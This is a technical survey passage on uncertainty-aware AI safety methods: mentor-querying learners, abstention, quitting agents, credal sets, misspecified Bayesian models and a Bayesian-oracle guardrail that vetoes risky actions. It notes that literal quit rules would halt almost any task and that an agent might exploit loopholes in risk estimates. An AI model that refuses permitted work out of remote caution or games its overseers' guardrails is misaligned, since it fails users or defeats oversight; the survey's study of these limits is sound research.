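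The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (One version of the result also requires the inputs to be spread out enough that an opponent cannot pick them exactly.) The second, local generalization, is that advice for one input remains nearly as good for similar ones. Using the mentor's action for x′ at another input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

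The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method. It also asks the mentor when it has no earlier advice to take the proposed action at a nearby input. The standard method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. For T steps and inputs with n dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

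Both the regret and the share of steps with questions go to zero as T grows. Over a million steps, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps for one-dimensional inputs, compared with a regret of 0.52 and questions on 72% of steps for ten-dimensional inputs. The guarantee is therefore weak for inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images, unless a few numbers can capture what matters about them.

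Plaut, Zhu and Russell chose distance over a Bayesian posterior because a posterior is hard to compute in complex environments. Their learner therefore asks for help when an input is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. It could ask about a tank on a sunny beach even if every plausible rule gave the same answer.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to tasks where actions affect later situations and the learner also has to earn rewards. They begin with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, a learner can only guess which is which. They prove that a learner with a mentor and local generalization can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even though it can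 never start over.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor and can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so trying it on slightly unfamiliar inputs can do only limited damage. The algorithm tries the policy within a region around the familiar inputs and abstains outside it. The region is larger when the learner has more rounds ahead, and the average loss per round goes to zero if the inputs all come from one fixed distribution.

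If every input is far from the familiar point, a cautious learner always abstains and so learns nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input lies 1,000 units away. The policy might earn 1 point each round, or it might lose 999. Trying it once could lose 999 points, while never trying it could mean missing out on 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem, and conclude that such a learner must keep abstaining. It would need outside information to act safely.

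### Agents that ask or quit

Experiments have begun to test whether agents ask for help at the right moments. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) gave CoinRun agents a supervisor who could help when the coin was no longer at the end of the level. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no measure computed from it could reveal that the coin was in an unexpected place.

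Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked. An ensemble and another established OOD detector did no better than asking at random at the start of levels. The two best methods were simple. One asked when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so a request was more likely the longer a level lasted. Plaut calls all the methods' success moderate at best. He notes that asking after a delay works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. Help might come too late in a game where reaching the wrong goal killed the agent.

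Language model agents can quit instead of asking for help. Plaut also describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) that tested 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment did not include a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

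The detailed instructions required an agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions. Followed literally, they would stop almost any task, since nearly every action is harmful under some conceivable hypothesis. Helpfulness fell only slightly, which suggests that the models ignored remote possibilities, as a cutoff like α would. But no designer had set that cutoff, and the average scores do not show which possibilities the models ignored.

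## Can one posterior express ignorance?

A learner that compares the loss from a mistake with the cost of asking needs a probability for the calculation, but the same probability can come from very different states of knowledge. Suppose a learner knows that one coin is fair. It also knows that a second coin has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, and it considers these equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but the coins differ in other ways:

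| | Fair coin | Double-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on both of the first two tosses | 25% | 50% |
| Heads on the second toss, if the first was heads | 50% | 100% |
| Mutual information between the first toss and the hypothesis | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A single posterior can express this difference, as long as the learner keeps its distribution over hypotheses and not just the averaged prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher James Joyce, between the balance of evidence, which is the direction it points, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. Precise Bayesians, who represent belief with one distribution, reply that weight shows up in how little new evidence moves a probability. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias,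 a first head raises its probability of heads from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head raises it only to 50.5%.

The same problem arises with the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses. Suppose the learner gets one double-sided coin from a mint that stamps both kinds in equal numbers, and another from a stranger who chose it in some unknown way. The learner may give each kind of coin 50% in both cases, and it will then respond to tosses of either coin in exactly the same way. A second coin from the stranger would be evidence about the stranger's habits, but the learner needs a prior over those habits to use it. Even odds between the "tank" and "sunny" rules are like the odds for the stranger's coin, though the same odds could also come from long experience of similar problems.

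### The cube factory

People often justify even odds with the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of a cube factory to show that these probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In the version in Rinard's *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* (2014), the factory makes identical cubes whose sides are at most 2 feet long. A side is either up to 1 foot long or between 1 and 2 feet, so indifference gives "up to 1 foot" a probability of 1/2. But the area of a face is at most 4 square feet, and indifference among the four one-square-foot ranges gives "up to 1 square foot" a probability of 1/4, even though both descriptions pick out the same cubes. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, divides the range by volume and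 gets 1/8.

One measurement would settle the size of the cubes, whichever prior the learner started with. The choice of prior matters more when hypotheses agree on the training data, because no amount of that data will correct their starting odds. Suppose a designer splits the "sunny" rule into "bright sky" and "sharp shadows", which always occur together, and gives all three rules equal prior probability. The probability of "yes" for the tank under cloud falls from 50% to 33%, only because the designer described the "sunny" rule in more detail.

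In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function, so treating settings equally is different from treating functions equally. The choice of parameter also matters in scientific models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a climate model that could use either the time ice spends in a cloud or the rate at which it falls. The two are inversely related, so a uniform prior over the time is not uniform over the rate.

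### Sets of distributions

Instead of choosing one prior, a learner can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex. The learner updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members all have exact opinions. Every member gives heads a probability of 50% for the fair coin, but their probabilities might cover the whole range from 0 to 100% for a coin of unknown bias.

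In the tank example, suppose the set contains every prior from even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of "sunny". For a tank in sunshine, every prior in the set leads to a probability of 100% for "yes". For a tank under cloud, the probabilities range from 11% to 50%, and a million familiar photographs would not change that range. The interval is wide only where the answer depends on the prior, so a system could use its width to decide when to ask for help.

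The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that one person, like a committee, can be in unresolved conflict, and that averaging hides the conflict. The statistician Peter Walley stressed that scant evidence need not single out one most probable hypothesis or one best action. Someone with a credal set can decline both sides of a bet, but a precise Bayesian who cares only about expected winnings must accept at least one, since the two sides have expected values of e and −e.

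Sets also make it easy to leave the relationship between two events unspecified. Suppose two safety alarms each fail one time in a hundred, and nobody knows whether they tend to fail together. The probability that both fail is then anywhere from 0 to 1%. A designer who treats the failures as independent gets 0.01%, which could be a hundred times too low. In machine learning, *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) argues that a set expresses ignorance more directly than a distribution, because a distribution adds assumptions to the judgment of which hypotheses are plausible.

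Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem supports credal sets in a different way. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. A credal set can explain both choices as a preference for known odds. But some economists think people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet usually has an advantage, and a single distribution can model that suspicion.

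### Trouble with credal sets

An observation can make a credal set's answers less definite, an effect called dilation. Suppose a learner is sure that the probability of a gas leak is 50%, and has a detector about which it knows nothing. If a member of the set thinks the detector is right with probability p, then after an alarm its probability of a leak is

½p / [½p + ½(1 − p)] = p

The members disagree completely about p, so the learner goes from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%. The same happens if the detector gives no signal. The philosopher Roger White raised this problem with a similar puzzle about a painted coin. He objected that a learner who knows in advance what its probabilities will be should already hold them.

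Defenders answer that each member of the set has updated correctly. A detector that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, and the learner doesn't know which it has. The two possible results also produce different sets, even though they give the same interval for the probability of a leak. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether a different updating rule, or a ban on certain sets, could avoid dilation. For a precise Bayesian, free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision. Because credal sets can dilate, this result needs qualification for them, and an agent that uses them might choose not to ask a question even when the answer is free.

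Evidence also cannot narrow a set of priors that expresses complete ignorance. In the earlier example, each label multiplies the odds for a rule by 9, so five labels multiply them by 59,049. If the prior probabilities of the rule range from 1% to 99%, the lowest posterior is then 99.8%. But if the priors range from 0 to 100%, so do the posteriors, because for any number of labels, some prior in the set is low enough to keep its posterior low. Walley accepted this consequence of a completely empty prior. Others exclude such priors or, like Moss (2020) in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, place conditions on the set as a whole.

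Rinard shows that this difficulty undermines the use of credal sets to solve the cube puzzle. The proposal was to give the same probability interval to both ranges of length and all four ranges of area. An interval from 0 to 1 does this but prevents learning. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, some distribution in the set must give 0.9 to the smallest range of area, which leaves 0.1 for the other three. Each of those needs at least 0.1, or 0.3 in total, so no such distribution exists. Rinard proves that every interval with endpoints strictly between 0 and 1 fails, and concludes that the puzzle favours neither sets nor single distributions. Bradley argues that some credal sets still do better than a single distribution at combining coherence, learning and indifference to how a problem is described.

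Another way to restore learning is to drop the hypotheses that fit the data badly. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds its sets from relative likelihood, the probability a hypothesis gives to the data divided by the probability the best-fitting hypothesis gives. A learner that keeps every hypothesis above a chosen ratio keeps both "tank" and "sunny", whatever their priors, because both have a relative likelihood of 1. It also keeps every grue-like rule that fits the photographs. With a rich enough list of hypotheses, the interval for any unseen photograph is 0 to 100%, so the designer has to narrow it by choosing which hypotheses to list, where before the prior narrowed it.

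It is also unclear how to act on a set. Adam Elga's example uses a coin of unknown bias and two bets, offered one after the other:

| | Heads | Tails | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | −10 to 15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −10 to 15 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet's worst case is worse than not betting, so a cautious agent that considers the bets one at a time refuses both and gives up a guaranteed 5 points. An agent that plans for the whole sequence accepts both. Elga first argued that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that some do. Those rules have odd consequences in other problems, and philosophers disagree about whether refusing both bets is irrational.

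### The case for one distribution

A precise Bayesian can say that assigning 50% to heads already expresses suspended judgement about a coin. More generally, the learner can choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits its evidence. This works well for coins, but the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what the neutral probability of more toothpaste coming next would be.

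A stronger reply is that a credal set needs choices as arbitrary as the ones it replaces. The interval from 11% to 50% for the cloudy tank came from a decision to stop at odds of 8 to 1. If the designer can defend that limit, they could use the same knowledge to form a distribution over priors, which averages out to a single prior. If not, the set's lower bound is no better justified than a single number would be. Some philosophers also hold that evidence always supports exact probabilities and that people fail to hold them only because they cannot compute them. Carr (2020) concludes more modestly that rational credences "may always be precise".

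A precise Bayesian can get much of the practical benefit of a credal set by repeating a calculation with several priors and seeing which answers change, without regarding the whole collection as a belief. In the earlier example, a 20-bit preference for "sunny" stopped the learner from asking about the cloudy tank. A second run with a 3-bit preference would show that the decision depends on the prior, and so would a credal set containing both priors. Neither method helps if every prior the designer tries favours "sunny" by 20 bits.

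### A comparison on equal terms

Most experiments on this question vary both the network and the way uncertainty is represented, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference in results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built a distribution and a credal set from the same predictions. For each input, they took between 4 and 10 predictions of the label probabilities from variational networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and three kinds of ensemble that need less computation. The distribution gives every prediction equal weight. The credal set contains every distribution that keeps each label's probability between the lowest and highest predicted for that label.

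These representations keep different information. Suppose four networks give "yes" a probability of 0 and a fifth gives it 1. The interval is 0 to 1, as it would be if they split three to two, but mutual information is 0.72 bits for the four-to-one split and 0.97 bits for the three-to-two split. The set therefore gives a single outlying network as much weight as a large minority, which is useful if that network may be right and unhelpful if it is simply a bad network.

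Wang and colleagues tried three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation. The table shows scores averaged over the six kinds of model, for selective prediction on tissue slides from hospitals with unfamiliar scanners and for detecting three kinds of OOD image.

| Representation | Measure | Tissue slides, selective prediction | House numbers, AUROC | Clothing, AUROC | Corrupted ship photographs, AUROC |
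|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.964 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| Distribution | Label-wise variance | 0.967 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 0.968 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Set | Generalized Hartley | 0.968 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| Set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Set | Entropy difference | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |

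Neither representation was better overall. The generalized Hartley measure, which reflects how many labels the set leaves open, was the best OOD detector. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the separate predictions lie from a central one, ranked highest for selective prediction, though by tiny margins. On house numbers, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which also uses distributions, gained 0.051. Switching from there to the best set-based measure gained only another 0.013. A comparison that used only mutual information for distributions would have greatly overstated the advantage of sets.

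The generalized Hartley measure also becomes impractical with many labels because it considers every possible group of them, which is 1,024 groups for 10 labels and more than 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the best-justified measures in an earlier review worked only with two labels, and that the volume of a credal set is of limited use with more than two. Wang and colleagues derived both representations from the same networks, so neither could contain a rule that all the networks had missed. If every network gives "no tank" a probability of 1, both the distribution and the set represent zero uncertainty.

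### When every hypothesis is false

A missing hypothesis is a different kind of ignorance, and wider intervals over the existing list do not cure it. Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which usually concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise per example from using the hypothesis's probabilities instead of the true ones. For n independent examples, the law of large numbers gives

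(1/n) × log₂ [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] → KL(truth, H₂) − KL(truth, H₁)

If H₁ is closer by even a small fixed amount, its odds grow exponentially with n. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) calls the closest parameter value "pseudo-true" and notes that it may have no meaningful interpretation. The KL divergence is an average over the training distribution, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about how the closest hypothesis behaves on other inputs.

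Suppose the correct rule, "tank", is missing from the list. The learner has only "sunny" and "vehicle", and each allows for one label error in ten. Among 100 training photographs, "sunny" gets 95 right and "vehicle" gets 90 right, because "vehicle" labels ten trucks as tanks. The odds are 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of "sunny". For a tank under cloud, the learner gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of only about 10%, even though "vehicle" predicts it. The mutual information between the rule and the label is almost zero because the learner has practically ruled out "vehicle" and attributes the remaining doubt to bad labels.

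In the original tank problem, more photographs did not change the odds. Here, with 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, the odds for "sunny" exceed 10⁴⁷ to 1. A check against familiar data would not reveal a problem either, because "sunny" had only five errors in a hundred, fewer than the ten it allows for.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a coin to show how misleading this concentration can be. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong. But a gap of 10 between heads and tails is ordinary in 100 tosses, and it gives odds of about a million to one for whichever hypothesis is closer to the observed frequency.

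If the true rate is 60%, the posterior settles on 80%. The learner's average surprise is then 1.12 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit when it gave both hypotheses equal weight and predicted 50%, so more data have made its predictions worse. A misspecified posterior's intervals may also contain the best available value far more or less often than their stated probability implies, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

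The model that the posterior settles on also depends on the source of the data. *Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data* (2020) shows that a learner trained on synthetic data settles on the model closest to the process that generated the data, which is generally not the model closest to the real population. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that the KL divergence is very sensitive to outliers, so a few corrupted records can change which model is closest.

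One common remedy, generalised Bayesian inference, raises the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each example counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds for "sunny" after 100 photographs are 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, and the cloudy tank gets a 30% probability of "yes". This keeps some useful doubt about the closest hypothesis. But a fixed power only slows the growth of the odds, which still reach 59,049 to 1 after 1,000 photographs. It also can't supply the missing rule.

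### None of the above

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that a learner should reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something not on the list". But the catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it has no clear likelihood. Suppose a learner gives it a prior of 10% and divides the rest between "tank" and "sunny". If the learner assumes that the catch-all treats each label as a coin toss, 100 correctly predicted labels reduce its probability to almost zero. If the learner assumes that any unknown rule would also fit the photographs, the catch-all stays at 10%. The learner cannot tell from the photographs which assumption is right, because both are about rules it has not thought of.

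A learner could instead keep the 10% in reserve and let it go to any answer. If its listed hypotheses give "yes" a probability p, the result is an interval from 0.9p to 0.9p + 0.1. This interval is 90% to 100% for a tank in sunshine, and the same for a tank on a beach, where "tank" and "sunny" agree. A fixed reserve therefore adds the same caution to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To be more cautious on the beach, the learner would need some idea of where its list is likely to fail, and novelty is one rough guide.

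In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide study learners that can add new hypotheses as they go. An earlier proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn, which formalised Shimony's idea, loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions approach those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe a version that restores a form of this guarantee, but such guarantees apply only once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

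Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the history of science that this period can last a long time. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had without thinking of another that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. A physicist in 1800 had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity. General relativity fitted almost all the same observations, but nobody would propose it for another century, so even a careful comparison of the available theories could not have revealed the ambiguity.

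The argument does not transfer directly to neural networks. Large networks can represent a vast number of functions, so a network's prior may include the "sunny" rule even if its designer never thought of it. However, a usable approximation to the posterior may not retain the relevant functions.

### A grain of truth

The 2016 MIRI talk, given by Jessica Taylor, did not require the learner's prior Q to be right, only to contain a grain of truth relative to the unknown right prior P. That is, for some fixed k and every hypothesis f,

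Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

Besides the learner's total surprise, this limits expected harm. Let loss(f) be the expected loss from a given policy if f is true, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying the assumption by k gives P(f) ≤ k × Q(f), so

expected loss under P = Σ P(f) × loss(f) ≤ Σ k × Q(f) × loss(f) = k × expected loss under Q

With k = 100, a policy that causes a catastrophe with probability 0.00001 according to Q has a true risk of at most 0.001. A designer can therefore keep the true risk below 0.001 even with a wrong prior, as long as the system follows only policies whose risk under Q is below 0.00001.

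The bound is exact in the worst case. If the policy is harmless under every hypothesis except one, where catastrophe is certain, and Q gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.00001 while P gives it 0.001, then the risk is 100 times higher under P than under Q. But if the risk is 0.00001 under every hypothesis, it is also 0.00001 under P. The factor of k matters only when the risk differs between hypotheses. In terms of credal sets, the designer considers every prior P that never exceeds k times Q and plans for the worst of them. With k = 100, that worst case equals the average loss over the most harmful 1% of Q's probability mass.

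The condition on losses is essential because, if gains can cancel losses, a policy can have an expected loss of zero under Q, and k times zero is still zero. The earlier "switch" policy, which earns 1 point in environment A and loses 100 in B, has an expected loss of zero when Q gives B a probability of 1 in 101. If P gives B a probability of 50%, the policy loses 49.5 points on average. The bound is therefore better suited to the probability of a catastrophe than to a total score.

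The bound also applies to a complete policy, including its planned responses to data, if the policy is judged before the data arrive. Once the learner has seen data D, Bayes' rule changes the factor from k to k × Q(D)/P(D), where Q(D) and P(D) are the probabilities the two priors gave the data. If the data were ten times as probable under Q as under P, a factor of 100 rises to 1,000, and a posterior risk of 0.00001 ensures only that the true risk is below 0.01. The learner can calculate Q(D), at least in principle, but not P(D).

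The assumption can require a very large k. If P puts all its probability on one true hypothesis, then k must be at least 1 divided by that hypothesis's probability under Q. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe would need a k of about 10³⁰, and no realistic policy would look safe enough. The requirement is easier to meet if P is a spread-out prior. If Q and P differ only in their description language, and no hypothesis is more than 20 bits longer in Q's language, a k of about a million is enough. To cap the true risk at 0.001, the system would still need policies with a risk below one in a billion under Q. A system that could find no such policy would do nothing, and choosing a larger k for safety makes this more likely.

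The training data do not determine k, because hypotheses that agree on those data can have very different probabilities under P. An approximation such as an ensemble of five networks also gives zero weight to every hypothesis that none of its members represents, and no finite k can compensate for that. Even with perfect samples from Q, a designer would need about 300,000 samples with no catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.00001.

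If Q leaves out a hypothesis to which P gives any probability, the bound fails completely. KWIK learning and any limit on harm that depends on a true theory being in the posterior have the same weakness. Taylor thought the real universe would not be among a learner's hypotheses because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. Other agents make this worse. As *Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem Using Bayes-Savage* points out, a system that learns what people want has to reason about a human it presumably can't simulate exactly, and in a two-way interaction neither side can simulate the other. The learner may then need a hypothesis it could never compute, whatever prior the designer chose.

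## Can a posterior over theories limit the harm an AI does?

The grain-of-truth bound multiplies a learner's average risk by a factor k that nobody can find from the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check on individual hypotheses instead of their average. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a theory, describes how the world produces observations and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Before an agent acts, a guardrail (a program that can veto actions) finds the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The guardrail rejects the action if that theory's probability of harm is above a set limit.

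They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. A majority vote works well if most members agree with that person about the danger, but otherwise the committee may approve something harmful. Following the most worried member would always be safe, but some members are far less credible than others, so the guardrail ignores theories with very low posterior probabilities.

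Suppose three theories remain after training:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The products add up to the Bayesian model average, 0.0087. If the limit is 1%, a guardrail approves the action whether it uses only the top theory or the average. But if theory C is right, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm.

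The result of the cautious check depends on the plausibility cut-off α, which works as it does for Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner. A theory counts as plausible only if its posterior, divided by the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, is at least α. This ratio is 0.09/0.99, or 0.091, for B and 0.01 for C.

| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Highest probability of harm |
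|---|---|---|
| Above 0.091 | A | 0.001 |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | A and B | 0.02 |
| 0.01 or below | A, B and C | 0.6 |

The guardrail rejects the action at any cut-off up to 0.091. The average, 0.87%, is still the right probability to use if the designer fully trusts the prior. The cautious check is for a designer who wants a limit on the risk in the actual world, whichever theory describes it.

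### Independent observations

The first of two theorems covers observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It assumes a finite or countable list of distinct theories, with a prior above zero for the true one. The posterior then converges on the true theory with probability 1, so after some number of observations, the true theory always has the highest posterior.

For this theorem, the guardrail uses no cut-off. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The theorem states that after N observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory gives. To see why, write p* and h* for the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and p and h for those of the theory that the guardrail picked. Then

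p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*

The first step holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because the guardrail picked the largest product. Dividing by p* leaves h ≥ h*.

In the example, the guardrail picks C and rejects the action. But the theorem gives no value for N, and the data don't show whether the learner has passed that point. Suppose C is the true theory but has a posterior of only 0.001, while B has 0.099. B then has the largest product, and the guardrail estimates a 2% risk when the true risk is 60%.

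The condition that all the theories differ also excludes the cases that matter most outside the training distribution. "Tank" and "sunny" give the same probabilities to everything in the training distribution, so they count as the same theory under this theorem. Suppose the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favor of "sunny", and some action has a harm probability of 0.1 under "sunny" and 0.7 under "tank". Multiplying each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability gives 0.089 for "sunny" and 0.078 for "tank", so the guardrail uses the harm probability from "sunny". If "tank" is right, the guardrail will underestimate the risk however many training photographs it is given.

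### Why the true theory stays plausible

The second theorem needs neither independent observations nor distinct theories. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. Write w for the true theory's prior and δ for the probability of failure that the designer will accept. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

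This holds at every step and for every action the guardrail considers. The proof has to show that the true theory is unlikely ever to fall below the cut-off. It follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which grows as the posterior shrinks. If pⱼ is the current posterior of theory j and Pⱼ(z) is the probability it gives to the next observation z, Bayes' rule makes the new reciprocal

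Σ pⱼ Pⱼ(z) / [p* P*(z)]

where the star marks the true theory. To find the expected value, multiply by P*(z), the real probability of z, and add up over all possible observations. P*(z) cancels, the probabilities in the numerator add up to 1, and 1/p* remains. (Observations that are impossible under the true theory drop out of the sum, which can only lower it.) So the reciprocal never rises on average.

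Suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory with the same prior as the true one gives heads a probability of 80%. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability starts at 2. Heads is misleading evidence and raises it to 2.6, while tails lowers it to 1.4. Because the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. In general, the chance that it ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α, so setting α below δ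 × w keeps the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true theory is kept, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

No general argument can improve much on this limit. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival predicts that observation with certainty. One time in twenty, the observation occurs and the true theory's posterior drops to 0.55%. It stays there forever if the two theories make identical predictions from then on.

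Accepting a lower chance of failure can greatly raise the bound on the risk. Suppose the true theory in the three-theory example had a prior of 0.2. If the designer accepts a 10% chance of failure, α can be just under 0.02, and the bound is 2%. If the designer accepts only 5%, α has to be under 0.01, so the guardrail keeps theory C and the bound rises to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that uses no cut-off. It divides the largest product of a theory's posterior and harm probability by δ × w. In the example, with a prior w of 0.1 and a failure chance δ of 5%, the bound is 0.006/0.005, or 1.2. This is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

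The second theorem does cover "tank" and "sunny". With prior odds of 8 to 1 against "tank" and a 5% chance of failure, a cut-off under 0.0056 keeps both rules. The guardrail then uses whichever rule predicts more harm. With a 20-bit preference for "sunny", the cut-off must be below about 0.00000005. The designer cannot tell from the training photographs which of these cut-offs is needed.

### The exploding bandit

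Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all had equal priors. The agent saw each arm's features but had to learn the hidden list from noisy rewards. If a reward went above a set threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing high rewards was dangerous.

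Each episode lasted at most 25 steps. At each step, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit, and the episode ended if no arms were left. The experiment compared both cautious guardrails with one that used the posterior average and one that "cheated" by using the true theory. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

With α near 1, the second theorem's guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better on both measures and sometimes worse on both. The first theorem's assumptions did not hold here, and its guardrail was about as cautious as the second's with a low α.

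When the limit was a 10% risk per action, the agent died often even with a guardrail that used the true theory. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The theorems bound the risk of each action separately, so the designer has to account for the number of actions when setting the limit.

In a separate test, the second theorem's guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. But the high overall rate of overestimates came from the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

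The experiment shows that the calculation works and how much α matters, but it gives the cautious rule little chance to beat the average. The program drew the hidden list from the agent's prior, so the average was as reliable as possible. A test with a badly chosen prior would show more about whether the extra caution is worthwhile.

### What the bounds assume

Both theorems, like the grain-of-truth bound, assume that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the posterior may not even converge. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two wrong theories, 80% heads and 20% heads, the odds will swing between the two theories forever, with no limit on how extreme they become.

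The guardrail also needs the posterior. A computer could check every theory in the bandit problem, but a theory covering everything an AI might affect would be too large to write down in full. Finding the most cautious plausible theory is harder than estimating the posterior, and the guardrail would have to do it before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to make these estimates quickly. They point out that such a network will make errors, and ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates, which is already a problem with reward models.

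The last requirement is a definition of harm. It can be imprecise, because each reading of an instruction can be a separate theory. But the method still needs evidence about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that evidence to future work.

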